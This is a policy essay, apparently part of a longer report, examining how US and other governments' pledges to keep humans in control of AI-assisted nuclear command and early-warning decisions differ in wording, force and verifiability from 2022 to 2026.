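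*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore argues that AI should be judged together with the forces it supports. For example, removing missiles from fixed silos would reduce the danger from a false warning even if the software never improved. The article takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles, and there are other arguments for keeping them.

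### The independent safety review

In the same part of the posture review as the pledge, the Department of Defense promised an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems. Congress had ordered the study in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the act required the Secretary of Defense to set up an independent advisory committee to conduct it. NTI, which had campaigned for the study, said it aimed to find ways to prevent unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken nuclear use, including use in response to a false warning.

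The last comparable study took place in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead a review of the nuclear command system. NTI says the government later adopted safeguards that the review identified.

The new study could have done more about AI than the pledge, because outside experts with access to secret information can ask how a warning reaches the President. According to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, the study finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. NTI does not report what the study found or whether it examined AI.

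NTI's examples of fail-safe measures mostly protect weapons from misuse. They include coded locks, physical safety switches and the two-person rule, which prevents anyone from launching or detonating a weapon alone. The two-person rule works well against one disloyal or unstable officer but is less useful against a false warning, because two people who trust the same screen will probably make the same mistake. In 2026 NTI called for a new generation of reviews that take AI into account, arguing that AI was already being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards.

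### Strategic Command's plans for AI

Since the review, Strategic Command has become openly interested in AI. In 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said it was "exploring all possible technologies" to help modernize NC3, according to TechSpot. That October he argued that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence, but stressed the need for "a human decision in the loop" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*).

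Cotton's phrase "a human decision in the loop" is better than the review's "a human" in one way, because it requires the person to decide something. It could also be narrower, since one human decision at the end of an automated process would satisfy it, whereas the review requires a person for all critical actions.

Shanahan reports that in March 2025 Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Accelerating decisions is a different goal from Mineiro's, which was to speed up analysis so that the President could take longer to decide. Cotton may have meant the same thing, but his words could also describe a system that speeds up the decision itself.

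His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued in this direction. At the command's annual Deterrence Symposium, he described integrating AI and autonomous systems as part of the current modernization, alongside new nuclear forces and a new NC3 system (Salem's *STRATCOM*). Elsewhere he said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for tasks including sensing, planning, and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage" (GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*). He added that the military should shape AI in a way that "preserves human judgment" and reduces the risk of miscalculation, but did not explain how.

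Correll also wanted the military to turn new tools into capabilities that "a commander refuses to deploy without". This is a reasonable ambition for most equipment, but such reliance on a warning system would be worrying, because an officer who can't imagine working without the software is unlikely to overrule it.

These statements do not show that AI now helps assess nuclear attacks. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's earlier remarks, unless "directly" excludes the supporting tools Cotton had in mind. By June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though work continued on using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattacks.

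Cybersecurity may be a good place to start, because a program that looks for intruders does not tell the President whether missiles are coming. But a defensive program that mistakenly cut off a radar's data during an alarm would affect what the President knew. Officials would have to decide whether the program's work was "critical to informing" the decision, and the 2022 review contains no test for this. A new review is unlikely to supply a test, because the Pentagon has no plans to produce another posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

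## How the nuclear pledge was restated from 2022 to 2026

The United States had already promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions two months before the posture review. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the three countries promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, quotes them as calling this "long-standing policy".

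The US government has restated the pledge several times since then, and the wording keeps changing. Some versions cover the information that reaches the President, while others cover only the decision or only the steps that carry it out.

| Text | What people must keep or do | Steps covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper with Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement" | Informing and executing | Political statement |
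| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop'" | Informing and executing | Statement of nuclear policy |
| Political Declaration, first version, February 2023 | "human control and involvement" | Informing and executing | Political statement |
| Political Declaration, revised, November 2023 | No nuclear provision | None | Political statement |
| National security memorandum and framework, October 2024 | A human in the loop; existing launch protocols | Informing and executing | Executive policy |
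| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | "positive human actions" | Executing | Law, but worded as a statement of policy |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "a human 'in the loop'" | Informing and executing | Political statement |

The working paper is slightly stronger than the posture review in two ways. First, it refers to human control, while the posture review refers to a human in the loop. An officer who only clicks "confirm" is in the loop, but it is harder to claim that he has control. Second, the working paper applies to decisions "concerning" nuclear use, which could include a decision to get weapons ready, while the posture review covers only decisions to start or stop nuclear use.

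The Trump administration's 2026 report keeps most of the posture review's sentence but omits the words "all actions critical to". This could strengthen the pledge, because a contractor could no longer argue that a particular task was not critical. It could also weaken the pledge, because if it no longer applies to each action, one person somewhere in the process might be enough. The drafters may just have wanted a shorter sentence, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of existing policy. But the Pentagon has no plans for another posture review, so the shorter version may be the fullest public one this administration produces. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the NPT Review Conference ended without consensus, so its members did not agree on any wording.

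### How the 2023 declaration lost its nuclear sentence

On February 16, 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department announced the Political Declaration on military AI, a list of about a dozen practices that the United States hoped other governments would adopt. The nuclear item repeated the working paper's language, with "we will" changed to "States should".

DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described the item as a call to keep AI out of nuclear employment. The item's wording doesn't go that far, because people can control and take part in a process that also uses a lot of AI. In posts cited by DefenseScoop, Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the declaration was non-binding but would be a "building block" for international rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive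 but Inadequate* (2023) was more critical. According to Depp, no other government publicly endorsed this first version.

The revised declaration won much more support. On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By March 2024 the number had passed 50. But the declaration no longer included the nuclear sentence. The text reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) does not contain the words "nuclear", "crisis" or "miscalculation", or any form of "escalate".

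Depp, then a researcher at the think tank CNAS, wrote that many of the signatories were reluctant to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that thinks nobody should have these weapons may not want to sign a rule about their proper use. Depp does not name the governments or quote a negotiator, but his explanation is plausible, and it makes the deletion poor evidence that Washington had lost interest. He expected the deletion to have little effect on American policy because the posture review's pledge still stood.

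Not every country can have shared the objection. In September 2024, at the next summit in the series, in Seoul, 60 of about 100 countries adopted a "Blueprint for Action", according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The blueprint restores the working paper's language almost word for word, but it only stresses that human control is "especially crucial" and doesn't commit any country to do anything. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China took part in the summit but did not sign.

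The revised declaration still covers nuclear systems in general terms, since missile-warning software is a military use of AI. It calls for governments to test their systems rigorously, to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior, and to train users "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The last of these was new in the November text. A government that followed this advice would probably have safer warning software, but it would not have promised that a person would check the warning.

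### What the narrower texts leave open

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024. The White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that China's own account adds the words "instead of AI". Both versions cover only the decision itself, not the steps that shape it beforehand, from the first sensor reading to the list of options, or the transmission of the order afterward.

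The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 became law a month later. In section 1638, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a key. A crew that only watched an automatic launch and could stop it, an arrangement known as a human on the loop, would not satisfy the principle. Section 1638 is therefore arguably stricter than the posture review at the execution stage, because a designer can't interpret it to allow that arrangement. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the section also concerns the validation of messages from commanders, which is relevant to the risk of forged orders.

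But section 1638 has no equivalent of "informing". Encode, an advocacy group that worked with congressional staff on the provision, reads it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while leaving the final authorization to humans (Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

Four hypothetical systems show how much depends on the pledge's wording. The answers are interpretations, since no court or government has ruled on these cases.

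| System | Posture review | Biden-Xi statement | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tells the President that an attack is under way, and no officer checks the finding first | Probably breaks the pledge | Permitted | Permitted |
| Software recommends one strike option, and an officer approves the recommendation without seeing the data | Probably permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Software sends the President's order directly to the missiles, with no crews | Breaks the pledge | Probably permitted | Conflicts with the principle |
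| The President approves responses in advance; software detects an attack and picks one; crews launch | Breaks the pledge | Unclear | Probably permitted |

The last system is a variant of the American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, with human crews added as the final step. A supporter could argue that the President had already made the decision and that the crews took positive action to carry it out. Only the posture review's broader wording clearly rules the system out.

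The first row is the most likely to matter soon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will play a larger role first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The hazards it lists include automation bias, software that invents information, and vulnerabilities that an enemy could exploit. All of these could distort what the President knows, even if a human still formally made the decision. The 1979 training tape incident would not have breached the Biden-Xi statement even if a computer had interpreted the tape and every officer had believed the result.

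A narrow text has some merit. Everyone understands what it means to decide to use a nuclear weapon, but two governments could argue for years about which actions are critical to informing that decision. Better warning software might also prevent false alarms, and a Congress that wanted those benefits had reason to avoid language that cast doubt on them. Congress may well have left "informing" out of section 1638 deliberately, but the omission still leaves early warning without a rule of its own in American law.

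### Statute, executive order and promise

Section 1638 appears to be the first statute to set US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Encode called it the first US policy on the subject, which is too generous if policy outside statutes counts, because the posture review came two years earlier. A President can't repeal section 1638 alone, but it would be hard to enforce. Its official title begins "Sense of Congress", a phrase that usually introduces an opinion, and its operative verb is "should". It sets no penalty for an official who automates part of the launch process, although doing so would go against the declared policy of the United States.

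In October 2024, Biden's national security memorandum and an accompanying framework turned a public promise into an instruction to officials, which had more immediate force inside the government. GZERO Media described the memorandum as explicitly prohibiting the use of AI "to skirt existing protocols around launching nuclear weapons". The framework forbade national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop in actions critical to informing or executing the President's nuclear decisions. But any President can withdraw such an instruction, and the protocols are secret, so the public would not know if they changed.

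The Senate's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further than section 1638. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would essentially prohibit nuclear launches by AI, as well as lethal force by AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". If that qualification also applies to nuclear launches, the ban would depend on a phrase that Directive 3000.09 has left undefined since 2012. Like section 1638, a ban on using AI "to launch" would not cover AI used at the warning stage.

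### What other nuclear powers have said

All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes have now endorsed human control in some form, and so have India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association lists no comparable statement from the other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea. Each government has chosen words that suit it:

- **Britain** promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The wording allows for AI in those systems.
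- **France** relies on the 2022 working paper, which it cited again in its own report to the 2026 conference.
- **Russia** told the same conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field. It opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the grounds that they have no clear legal definition.
- **China** wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must remain under human control.
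- **India** declared in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. This is not limited to decisions to use them, so it could include raising an alert level.
- **Pakistan** supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

Russia's objection to vague terms is self-serving but fair. The phrase "a decisive role" is no clearer than the terms Russia objects to. The Chinese phrase about responsibility is also weaker than it sounds, because a leader can take full responsibility for a decision based entirely on a machine's report.

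### The Trump-Xi understanding

President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He did not mention nuclear weapons. He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

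Trump said the leaders agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In China's official account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The account presents the remark as Xi's own view and does not mention military AI or the agreement Bessent described.

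If Bessent's report is accurate, the understanding is broader than the Biden-Xi statement in one respect, since it covers conventional war. An AI attack on satellites, for example, falls outside every version of the nuclear pledge but might count as a major military action. The understanding is weaker in other respects, since a person can be "involved" without having "control".

Bessent also gave three versions of the agreement in a single interview. The first covered "any military decisions" and, read literally, would rule out every weapon that selects its own targets. The second covered "major military actions". The third was that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved, which leaves open how much autonomy is acceptable once the operation has begun. Neither of the last two would cover the uncrewed boats at the disputed reef, because sending one more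 boat is never a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

An earlier agreement may prove more useful in a crisis. In September 2026 the two countries decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Either government could use the channel to explain that a threatening move was only a software fault, but whether that would take minutes or days depends on details they have not publicly settled. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put Bessent's version in writing if both accept it.

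### Can anyone check?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". In earlier arms control, satellites could observe missile silos, submarines under construction and missile tests. Satellites cannot see software, and most AI development is civilian work done indoors. Even inspectors inside a command center would need to examine the code actually running on its computers, and the owner could disguise its purpose. A government is also unlikely to show a rival how it detects an attack.

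The difficulty is greatest for "informing", which involves many programs in many places. Execution is somewhat easier. A government could invite foreign officers to watch a crew turn its keys. This would show that the equipment was built for people, but it would not rule out an automatic backup or show that the crew would still be there in wartime.

Domestic overseers, such as members of Congress and auditors with the right clearances, are in a better position because they can ask how a warning reaches the President and who checks it on the way. The posture review's broad wording helps them by giving them grounds to ask about every stage. They would still need someone to decide which actions are critical.

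### Is an uncheckable promise worth having?

One objection to these pledges is that they forbid something nobody wanted to do. According to The Edge Singapore, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged after the Lima meeting that the agreement did not arise from a fear that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* calls the idea of letting a computer decide whether to launch absurd and reports no known serious proposal to do it. The pledges may even do harm if leaders conclude that they have dealt with nuclear AI and stop asking about the warning systems.

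Sullivan answered that human control over nuclear use was "a good place to start". There is some evidence that the pledge places at least some constraint on governments. According to GZERO Media, China resisted making a public declaration until November 2024, and it would have had little reason to resist an empty promise. The pledge has also spread to India and Pakistan, which Depp listed in March 2024 among the nuclear-armed states that had made no statement on the subject. An official in any of these countries who wanted to build a dead hand, a system for automatic nuclear retaliation, would now have to justify breaking the pledge or keep the system secret, and secrecy would defeat much of its purpose as a deterrent.

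This argument is strong for the dead hand but much weaker for early warning. The pledge that has spread is mostly the narrow one, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, which included language about informing decisions, and two months later accepted a sentence about the decision alone. The wording may not have been the reason, but so far China has not accepted a text that also covers the information given to the President.

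Depp wanted the United States to pursue the broader sentence in the regular meetings of the five NPT nuclear powers, but recognized that Russia in particular might resist. If that failed, the United States, Britain and France could seek wider support for their working paper and use it to press Russia and China. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce the principle.

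Limits that a country sets for itself need no verification by a rival. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests favoring uses of AI where mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the output, the criteria for success are clear, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. A program that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets all four conditions easily, but one that has three minutes to judge whether an attack is under way fails at least the first two, however well it performs in tests.
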